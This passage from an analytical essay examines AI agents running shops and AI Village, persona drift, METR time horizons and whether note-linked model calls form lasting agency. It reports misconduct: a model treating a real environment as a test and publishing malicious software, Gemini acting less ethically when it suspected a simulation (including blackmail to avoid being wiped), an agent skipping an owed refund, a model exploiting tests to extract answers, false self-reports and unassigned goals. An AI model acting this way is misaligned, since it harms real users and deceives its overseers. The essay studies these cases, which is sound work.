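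When the agents wanted to phone venues for their park event, o3 made up a phone and insisted that it could handle the calls. Claude Opus 4 recognised that it couldn't make them, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked the organisers to do it. An invented phone is weaker evidence of confusion than an invented blazer, because software can have a phone line, as Luna does in San Francisco. The human names that two agents adopted, Olivia Zhao for o3 and Claude Sinclair for Sonnet, are weaker evidence still, because things that aren't human, such as boats, are often given names.

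Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most interesting case because it also ran the office shop. AI Digest noticed that the Claude models in the Village tended to hesitate before declaring themselves "not a robot" on web forms. A form like that directly raises the question of being an AI, while a plan for an experiment requires someone to be physically present. The model may have had no settled view of what it was, and its answer may have depended on which role fit the text it was given.

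### "In this simulation"

By late 2025 the Village's agents more often assumed that they were in training or a test. On 31 December, Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning included "It's Day 274, December 31st, 2025 in this simulation". Kozobarich and Horwitz, regular viewers with no connection to the project, also describe the model's belief in a "simulated 2025" in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*. They suspect that a smaller model rewrites the thoughts shown to the public, so the wording may not be Gemini's own.

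Gemini's doubts seem to come partly from the date. A model's training text stops at some date, so anything later looks like the future to it. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes the model judging a real article to be fictional because it thought November 2025 hadn't arrived and GPT-5 didn't exist. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the model considers whether its clock is wrong when it encounters news from 2026, though it nearly always reaches a reasonable answer.

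Claude Mythos 5 made a similar inference in a much shorter run, with worse consequences. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the model had wrongly been told it had no internet access. It considered whether it was on the real internet, but took the year 2026 as proof that the environment was staged and published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems.

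An agent that believes it is human is wrong about what it can do, and people soon notice when it promises to bring their drinks in person and nobody arrives. The mistake is harder to notice when an agent believes its customers are simulated, because it can still answer every message and fill every order normally while being wrong about whether anyone can get hurt. Suppose such an agent cares only about real people and is 90% sure that a customer is software. It would then give a $20 refund it owes that customer only as much weight as $2, and it could refuse the refund without its messages revealing why.

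An agent's belief that it is in a simulation can also be correct, as it was when Claude Fable 5 reasoned in Vending-Bench that it could skip a refund. Developers therefore can't simply train a model never to suspect a simulation. They could train it to treat people as real whenever it isn't sure, though it would then sometimes be needlessly polite to software.

A model's behavior also seems to depend on what kind of simulation it suspects. In Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware*, researchers ran Gemini 560 times in three sets of tests. In one set, it could blackmail an executive to avoid being wiped; in the others, it could falsify records or look up the answer to a puzzle. Gemini acted unethically more often than its average when it took the scene for a puzzle or a simulation without consequences, and less often when it suspected a safety test or a trap. The researchers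 don't claim that the belief caused the behavior, and a model already inclined to break a rule might use "simulation" as an excuse.

### What set Claudius off?

Anthropic's instructions described Claudius as an owner with a "home office". That role fits its claims about signing a contract and handing over goods, since an owner can do both. But the instructions also said "You are a digital agent" and left the physical work to people. The shop had been running for at least 18 days when the claims started on 31 March, so if the prompt had stayed the same, the owner's role can't explain the timing. The Village's agents also planned to turn up in person, without being owners of anything.

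The human writing in the training data explains the details better. In most text, someone who offers to deliver an order in person is human. Businessmen in stories often wear a blazer and tie, and many people have written about 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. But the training data doesn't explain why the confusion began on 31 March either, since it didn't change that day.

A tendency to stay consistent with a long history can explain the order of events. Once Claudius had mentioned Sarah, it could either withdraw the claim or defend it. Saying it had signed a contract in person supported the idea that it knew people at Andon Labs, and if it could attend a signing, it could also deliver a drink. The joke fits too, because it let Claudius go back to being an AI without having to explain away what it had said. But the history also included the employees' corrections, and the claims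 stopped when the history was longest, which is harder to explain this way.

An agent's notes are part of its history too, and *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* (Tekofsky, 2025) observes that an agent's character in the Village depends on what it chooses to record and how it words those notes. An agent can also take on a character that someone else suggests, as Claude Opus 4 did when it briefly adopted the persona of a Dungeons and Dragons villain at the suggestion of a visitor to the chat.

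The set-up had also misled Claudius. It thought it was using email when its customers were on Slack, and Andon Labs' staff were secretly playing the wholesaler. Claudius discovered some of this, although Anthropic doesn't say when. Because the suppliers it wrote to were really Andon Labs, Claudius might easily have invented one more contact at the firm, and its distrust of the firm wasn't absurd. But the disguised supplier doesn't explain why Claudius thought it could wear a tie.

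These explanations can all be partly right. Human writing probably supplied the details, the owner's role made them relevant, and the argument over Sarah gave Claudius something to defend. Anthropic could test this by running the model many times from the record up to the first mention of Sarah, removing the owner's role in some runs and the employee's objection in others, and counting how often the model claimed to be human.

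### Models as players of roles

Anthropic wrote that Claudius seemed to "snap into" role-playing as a real human. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a model trained to predict text can play many characters by predicting what each would say. Developers then train it to play one in particular, the helpful AI assistant. The paper cites Shanahan and colleagues, who argue that role-play is a useful way to understand how these models behave. If this is right, Claudius's behavior was less of a departure from normal than it sounds, because the model was already playing a character. The question is then why it switched to another.

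Lu and colleagues looked for the assistant character inside three models with public weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each model 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost. Each role had five versions of its instructions, and the model answered the same 240 questions under each version. The researchers then averaged the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, over the answers in which it fully played a role. They subtracted this average from the average when the model answered as itself. The difference is a direction they call the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position along it measures how close the model is to its usual character.

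They then pushed the models away from the assistant by adding a multiple of this direction to the activations. When they gave Qwen the job of a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. After a push, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. When given the job of an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Claudius did something very similar when it invented a human life to go with an ordinary job. A similar push affected other models differently. Gemma rarely became human and tended to choose software-like names, while Llama's new characters were evenly split between human and nonhuman.

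Lu and colleagues also pushed models that had not yet received assistant training *towards* the assistant character. Those models increasingly described themselves as helpful people, such as therapists and consultants. The researchers conclude that the assistant derives mainly from human characters and only later becomes associated with being an AI. This suggests how Claudius could keep its professional manner while no longer presenting itself as software.

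### How far a conversation can shift the character

Lu and colleagues next had the models talk with another AI playing the user, for up to 15 exchanges. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant persona in coding and writing but drifted far from it in therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI.

The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change since the previous reply. A model's position therefore depended mostly on what the user had just asked, though each question also reflected the conversation before it. This makes it less likely that a long history alone would cause such an episode.

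Requests for practical help kept the models in character, while pressing them to reflect on their own nature moved them out of it. Most shop work is practical, but an argument about whom Claudius had met, followed by questions about how it could wear a tie, required it to talk about itself. The employees may therefore have prolonged the episode by asking sensible questions meant to end it.

Ordinary requests could also bring a model back to its assistant persona. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a broker of inside information. It moved further from the assistant persona when the user asked about its background, and returned after enough requests for explanations. It had consistently complied with harmful requests before, but then refused the next one in half of the repeated runs. Orders for drinks might have helped Claudius in the same way, though Anthropic doesn't report what customers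 were asking for just before it recovered.

The researchers also tested a remedy that they call activation capping. If *h* is the activation, *v* the Assistant Axis with a length of one, and *τ* the lowest position allowed, the program replaces *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position. With a floor of 5, a position of 2 gives a minimum of −3, so the program adds 3*v* and the position rises to 5. A position of 7 stays as it is. Applied at several layers at once, capping cut harmful answers to prompts that assign a bad character by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

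These experiments didn't closely match the shop's conditions. The three models were much less capable than frontier models and didn't reason before answering. They had no tools or notes, and their longest conversations were far shorter than weeks of trading. Capping also requires access to the model's activations, which Anthropic has for Claude but an outside shop operator doesn't.

### Confusion, concealment and consciousness

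An agent can only hide that it is an AI if it treats that as true. Luna withheld the fact from job candidates because it expected some to leave, and Mona posed as an employee because it thought officials would prioritise a human. A model can also be instructed to pass as human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human than Real Humans*, people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when researchers had instructed it to adopt a persona, and far less often without those instructions.

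Claudius doesn't fit this pattern. It kept to its claim when employees challenged it, then tried to alert security, which a deliberate impostor would be unlikely to do. The difference matters for prevention because a rule requiring agents to disclose that they are AIs would have covered Luna's interviews, but an agent that has lost track of being an AI could follow the same rule and still introduce itself as a person.

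Neither confusion nor concealment is evidence of consciousness. Claudius wrote about a blazer it didn't have, and Qwen claimed a birthplace when researchers changed some numbers, so a model's statements about itself are poor evidence of what it is. The alarmed tone of Claudius's messages is poor evidence too, since it comes from the same text as the claim about the blazer. These cases don't show that language models lack experiences either, because a conscious being can also be badly wrong about itself.

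### How often does it happen?

Nobody has published figures on how often agents take themselves for humans. Anthropic describes one episode in its office shop and warns against generalising from it, and Tekofsky writes only that Village agents "occasionally" made the mistake. The named examples come from models released in the first half of 2025.

Two later models were mistaken about who was acting, though neither claimed to be a person. While playing chess, Gemini 3 Pro seemed to think that a human was operating its computer, and that this person had slowed down and needed coffee. In 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 apparently concluded that someone had impersonated it in AI Village. An observer's post, *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, uses time-stamped records to argue that nobody had.

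The accounts of Luna, Mona and the Village's 2026 goals mention no 2026 model that believed it was human. This is weak evidence that newer models are immune, partly because their tasks gave them less opportunity to make the mistake. At the Village's June 2026 event, for example, Schiavo attended in person on the agents' behalf. A fairer test would give current models the 2025 assignment, with no human helper, and check whether any of them plans to attend.

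## Do short model calls joined by notes add up to lasting agency?

An agent built from short model calls joined by notes can pursue a goal for weeks, at least in routine work where something catches its mistakes. In the live shops and AI Village, a person usually caught them. Newer models seem to need less help, but no live run removed all help to test how long the agent would last. The runs also can't show whether training on short tasks limits how long a model can stick to a goal.

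### Who did what

An observer can check at least five parts of agency in an agent's records. In the ginger beer example, deciding to stock the drink is choosing a subgoal, and selling it at the promised $2.50 is keeping a commitment. If only 20 of the 24 bottles arrive, the agent has to notice the error and recover by getting the other four. Continuing without prompts means looking for the next product on a day when nobody messages the agent.

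An agent can have some of these parts without the others. For example, Claudius could plan to end its discounts but could not keep to the plan.

The table lists what the model, the scaffold and people mainly supplied in each run. It is based on published accounts, which describe odd incidents more fully than ordinary days, so some entries are rough. Vending-Bench 2 is included for comparison because nobody helps the agent during a simulated run.

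| Run | Model | Scaffold | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Subgoals, some commitments | Continuing, storage for notes | Noticing most errors, suggesting new products |
| Project Vend, phase two | Subgoals, setting its own reminders | Continuing, commitments (order records, required price checks) | Noticing errors, undoing bad deals, approving purchases |
| AI Village | Subgoals, more of the recovery by late 2025 | Continuing, prompts to write notes | Main goals, noticing many false claims, helping agents that gave up |
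| Andon Market | Subgoals, writing its own rules | Continuing, storing the rules, flagging some breaches | Noticing missed commitments, prompting recovery |
| Andon Café | Subgoals | Continuing | Noticing unsuitable orders |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Subgoals, noticing errors, recovery | Continuing, storage for notes and reminders | Nothing during the run |

The scaffold kept every agent going by starting each new model call. In the first Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson had the scaffold send the message "Continue on your mission by using your tools" whenever the model replied without calling a tool. In a live shop, messages from customers also prompt the agent to continue.

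The scaffold's message kept the loop running but didn't ensure that an agent would recover. After Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared its business dead, the scaffold gave it hundreds of chances to reconsider, but it never did. Gemini 2.0 Flash got the same message and also gave up, but it recovered more than 800 messages later.

People noticed most of the problems in the live runs. But after one instruction to open a shop and make a profit, Luna designed Andon Market's brand and chose its stock, prices and opening hours. Stan's claim that every decision of consequence there has followed a human prompt is therefore too strong, though it fits Luna's forgotten attendance policy. If the first instruction counts as the prompt for everything Luna did afterwards, then most human managers also act only when prompted.

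The same article describes an incident in June 2026 when Luna was offline and nobody could fill in. Two visitors from Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, tried to buy mugs, but nobody had authorised the employee on duty to accept any form of payment. The visitors then spent about two weeks dealing with emails, failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived broken. An employee with a card reader and permission to use it could have completed the sale on the spot.

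### Why recovery can matter more than avoiding errors

If an agent has a 2% chance of going off course each hour and never recovers once it does, it has roughly a 4% chance (0.98^160) of staying on course for 160 hours, about a month of full-time work.

Now suppose that, once off course, the agent has a 20% chance of recovering in each hour. Let *x* be the share of time it spends on course in the long run. It goes off course at a rate of 0.02*x* per hour and recovers at a rate of 0.20(1 − *x*). These rates balance when *x* = 0.20/(0.20 + 0.02), or about 91%. On average, the agent stays on course for 50 hours, then spends five hours off course.

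It still makes just as many errors while on course, so only 4% of its months are free of them.

| Hourly chance of going off course | Hourly chance of recovery | Months entirely on course | Average share of the month on course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 4% | 29% |
| 1% | 0% | 20% | 49% |
| 2% | 5% | 4% | 74% |
| 2% | 20% | 4% | 91% |

Halving the error rate helps much less than adding even a 5% chance of recovery. To spend 91% of the month on course without ever recovering, the agent would have to go off course only about once in 850 hours, 17 times less often than it does. Making an agent compare its notes with its bank balance twice a day is probably easier than making it 17 times more accurate.

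Customers or staff may account for part of the 20% recovery rate. If the agent alone would recover in 2% of hours and those people supply the other 18 points, their leaving would cut the long-run share of hours on course from 91% to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.02), or 50%. Someone who had seen only the supervised shop couldn't predict that fall. This is the main reason the profits in Anthropic's office are such weak evidence about the agent alone.

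### Where the constant rates fail

In practice, an agent probably becomes less likely to recover the longer it stays off course, because its prompt and notes fill up with the false account. Suppose one departure in ten is permanent, as Sonnet's was, and the rest have the usual 20% chance of recovery each hour. About a quarter of runs would then be permanently off course by the end of 160 hours, and about 95% by the end of 1,600. The 91% figure would no longer describe the long run, and an agent's success over a month is therefore weak evidence of how it would do over a year.

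The error rate can also rise, because some models make more mistakes after seeing their earlier ones and customers share the tricks that work. Errors also come in clusters. Nobody interrupted Claudius and Seymour Cash's overnight exchanges, so errors could continue all night.

An agent's mistakes can also do more harm in some hours than in others. Five hours of pointless messages at night cost little beyond the price of running the model, while in one bad hour in the newsroom the agent could give away a PlayStation. The agent can fix a wrong price before the next sale, but a false sketch is harder to correct once it has reached the police. Actions that the owner can't undo need to be checked beforehand, however often the agent recovers from its mistakes.

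### A one-hour model in a month-long job

Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran Anthropic's shop for about five weeks, yet METR (2026) estimates that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take human experts 60 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, that task length is at least 16 hours. Both figures come from version 1.1 of METR's task suite.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker that added Mythos Preview in May 2026, bases an agent's time horizon on how long tasks take skilled people. METR times people on each task and averages their successful times. The agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which predicted success is 50%.

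One simple curve of this kind gives a success rate of *h*/(*h* + *t*), where *h* is the horizon and *t* is the length of the task. With a 16-hour horizon, it predicts 16/20, or 80%, on four-hour tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the same figure for Mythos Preview, a four-hour horizon at 80% success. For a 160-hour task, the curve predicts 9% with a 16-hour horizon and 0.6% with a one-hour horizon. METR's tasks don't support predictions for tasks that long. But if a month in a shop were one long task of this sort, hardly any 2025 model should have managed it.

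Running a shop isn't one long task in METR's sense. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

Shop work lies somewhere between the two, because its jobs are short but depend on one another. Human shops still split the work between shifts, and the evening staff rely on the till, the order book and a note from the morning. With good records, a month of shopkeeping becomes a long series of short jobs. Sonnet 3.7 could do most of them, but it lost money because it did several badly and its records didn't stop it from repeating its mistakes.

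### How far to trust the horizons

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, so two models both listed at "at least 16 hours" could differ greatly. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite has few very long tasks, and that the human completion times for those tasks are more often guessed than measured. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

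Cheating also makes the measurements uncertain. METR's (2026) result for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model exploited the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. People usually quote the result as a property of the model, but it partly depends on the software around it, since METR believes the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

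A horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do every shorter task. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Many of its failures therefore came from the kind of task rather than from chance. This is another problem for the recovery calculation, because trying again won't help an agent with a task it always fails.

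The tasks behind METR's time horizon mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work: a program can score every task, none involves other agents, and few involve scarce resources or heavy penalties for a single mistake. A shop has pushy customers, a limited budget and sales it can't reverse, so the time horizon doesn't measure most of what went wrong for Claudius.

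METR has since added far longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models were weaker where success required judgement. The models designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

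Data from work inside AI companies gives much shorter horizons. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure includes an adjustment for vague or impossible requests. By his estimate, extrapolations from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert who knows the project may finish up to ten times faster. Even so, an 80% horizon of nine or 16 minutes would fit the view that running a shop consists of many short jobs, most of which an agent can do, with enough failures to keep a supervisor busy.

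### Are the agents just missing some skills?

On the most hopeful reading, agents fail because they lack particular skills and tools, and both are improving quickly. The agents that joined AI Village in late 2025 stayed on task longer than earlier ones. Some early failures had simple causes, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's missed clicks, and Tekofsky expects agents like it would do better if they could work only through text.

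The trend continued in 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents rose from 13% in March to 35% in October on research tasks of four to eight hours, and from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours. The best score on Vending-Bench 2 also nearly tripled in less than a year. None of these results shows a limit beyond which a better model stops helping.

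If this reading is right, each new generation should need fewer reminders and rescues, and should make its remaining mistakes on harder work. Some results don't fit this prediction. Claude Opus 4.8 earned much less in the simulated shop than Opus 4.7. Luna, running on the newer Claude Fable 5, logged a 91-minute late opening as "no issue", though recognizing the lost sales should have been easy for a model that can write software. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run its models, so the gaps aren't closing evenly.

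This reading is hard to test because it can explain any failure afterward as a missing skill. A measure of goal-directedness would help, such as a comparison of what an agent does for its goal with what it has shown it can do. Suppose an agent finds the cheapest supplier for nine orders in ten when it has no other work, but for only three in ten while it runs a shop. It is using a third of its ability in the shop. If a newer model finds the cheapest supplier every time in the separate test but still for only three orders in ten in the shop, a missing skill doesn't explain its failures there.

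Claudius probably had this kind of gap when it quoted prices for tungsten cubes, because it had a search tool and used it competently for other products. The investment experiments by Arike, Menon and their colleagues measured only whether an agent's purchases kept serving its assigned goal. An operator could combine the two by giving its shop agent each job twice, once on its own and once in the middle of a busy week.

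### Or is their persistence borrowed?

On a more sceptical reading, the agents persist only because something outside the model keeps them going. The strongest evidence is how much the scaffold and people had to do, from calling the model to writing the second shop's procedures. After AI Village's organisers closed the chat to viewers, they still stepped in when agents seemed to give up or got stuck on technical problems.

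Agents' behavior when left alone also supports this view. Claudius and Seymour lost focus on the shop at night, and GPT-4o mini often did nothing once it had no daily fee to pay.

This reading predicts that agents will soon stop or drift off task without the supports, and that a weak model with strong supports will do nearly as well as a strong one. The second prediction is clearly wrong. In the first Vending-Bench, and again in AutoVend, models with the same scaffold and mission earned very different amounts, so the scaffold can't explain the differences.

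Agents have also kept doing things nobody asked them to do. o3 worked on spreadsheets for weeks even though its prompt repeatedly gave a different goal, and Tekofsky concludes that some agents' habits overrode explicit instructions over time. In the July 2026 incident at the AI company Hugging Face, agents that OpenAI was testing jointly pursued an aim nobody had assigned them. This persistence may still depend on notes or messages from other agents, but the instructions don't explain it.

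People rely on supports as well. A shop manager has opening hours, an alarm clock, invoices with due dates and an owner who asks about the takings, and we still say that the manager runs the shop. A better test of agency is whether the manager would replace a missing support, for instance by writing down a delivery date when the order system fails. Claudius could set its own reminders in phase two, which is a small step in that direction, although Anthropic had to build the tool first.

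### Or is the whole system the agent?

Perhaps the agency belongs to the model and its notes together, rather than to the model alone. A company can honour a twenty-year lease after everyone who signed it has left, because its records and procedures preserve the commitment. Philosophers have long debated whether a forgetful person's notebook can count as part of their mind. The question is a practical one for language-model agents, because the model can't remember last week without something like a notebook.

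The argument that short calls can form a long-term agent works like a proof by induction. Suppose each call starts from an accurate record of the situation, takes a step that serves the goal and leaves an accurate record behind. Every later call then starts under the same conditions, so the chain could continue for as long as someone kept running the model. Each call only has to take the next step and write the next note, and a model trained only on short tasks could learn to do both.

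The second office shop is a good example of how notes can join short model calls into a lasting agent, since its order records and reminders carried commitments from one call to the next. On this view, an agent can also persist through a change of model. Luna's shop kept trading after switching models, and retired agents can return to AI Village with their memories intact.

The argument by induction implies that better records will help even when the model stays the same. The results are mixed. A different general-purpose scaffold made no obvious difference to Claude Opus 4.5 in AI Village, and Claude Opus 4.8's many notes didn't save its vending business. The argument also depends on every record being true, but agents regularly write false ones, and later calls can then pass on the mistake in the same way they pass on a commitment.

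It is also hard to decide which people count as part of the system. If it includes everyone who rescues the agent, then almost any program with a competent manager counts as a lasting agent, and the claim predicts nothing. The claim is useful only if researchers decide in advance what the system includes. One reasonable choice is to include software and people in routine roles, such as the person who stocks the fridge, but exclude anyone who steps in because the agent made a mistake.

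By that standard, the second office shop came close to lasting agency for ordinary orders but fell well short in cases involving onions, shoplifters and elections. I think the whole-system reading fits the live shops best, because the clearest improvements came from records and checks that short calls could use. But the model still matters. In Vending-Bench 2, newer models keep a simulated business going for a year without anyone stepping in to help, so the model itself must now do more to notice problems and recover from them. The sceptical reading explains the live runs of early 2025 much better than these later simulations.

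### Why the runs can't settle the effect of training

In outcome-based reinforcement learning, an episode is one attempt at a task. One plausible argument is that short episodes would prevent long-term agency. If every episode ends within an hour, training never rewards a note that becomes useful three weeks later or penalizes a shortcut that causes problems a month later. A model might even learn to make its work look finished by the end of the hour, which would help explain some of the false reports in AI Village.

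Many short training episodes could still prepare a model quite well for a long run, if the skills transfer. Before any reinforcement learning, models train on text that includes diaries, ledgers, project plans and letters about late deliveries, and they may learn from it how a careful person handles a long job. Checking a balance or correcting an invoice also takes the same skill on day 30 as on day one.

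The live runs don't show which of these arguments is right, because the companies behind the models don't publish the lengths of their training episodes. When Sonnet 4.5 helped run a profitable shop, it may have succeeded despite training only on short episodes, or it may have trained on long ones that outsiders don't know about. Claudius's discounts could likewise come from short episodes, from training to be helpful or from poor notes, and the losses would look the same in each case.

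Publishing the lengths of training episodes would help but wouldn't be enough to isolate their effect, because newer models also differ in size, data and amount of training, and operators usually improved the scaffold at the same time. Episode length is also ambiguous. A program can split a coding task of many hours into separate contexts joined by summaries, so a developer could describe the same training as one long episode or several short ones.

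Reinforcement learning favours tasks with quick, clear answers, but a simulation can run a year of shopkeeping fast enough that a developer could already train a model on it. Outsiders therefore have even less reason to assume that a model was trained only on short tasks.

### An experiment that could

A developer could train two copies of one model on the same shop jobs, such as quoting, ordering and handling refunds. One copy would practise in episodes of at most 50 steps, while the other would do the jobs as part of a continuous business, in episodes of 5,000 steps. Both would have the same tools and, at first, the same total number of training steps.

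If both copies train for ten million steps, the copy trained on short episodes gets 200,000 final scores, one per episode, while the copy trained on long episodes gets only 2,000. If the second copy did worse, it might have had too little feedback. The developer would therefore need a third copy that trains on short episodes but stops after 2,000 scores.

All three would then run the same simulated shop for a year, with and without stored notes, and with and without a supervisor program that corrects errors, for a total of 12 conditions. Twenty runs of each, or 240 runs, would cost about $25,000 to $194,000 at the prices Andon Labs paid for a Vending-Bench 2 run with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Training the copies would cost extra. With twenty runs per condition, a success rate of 50% would still have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so detecting small effects would take more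 runs.

The researchers should also plant the same problems in every run. They could insert a false note that a delivery has arrived, remove a reminder, or let a week pass without a customer message. They could then record whether the agent noticed, how long it took to recover, and whether it looked for work in the quiet week. A final balance alone would combine these abilities, and a lucky choice of products could hide a poor recovery rate.

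If missing skills are the main problem, copies that do equally well on the separate jobs should also do about equally well over the year, however long their training episodes were. If persistence comes from the notes and the supervisor, all three copies should deteriorate badly once both are removed. On the whole-system reading, a copy trained on short episodes can keep up with the one trained on long episodes while it has reliable notes, but will fall behind when it loses them.

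If a short-trained copy recovered from the planted errors and ran the shop for a year without the supervisor, that would refute the claim that short training prevents long-term agency, at least for this kind of business. The claim would be much better supported if only the long-trained copy managed this, provided both copies had done equally well on the separate jobs.
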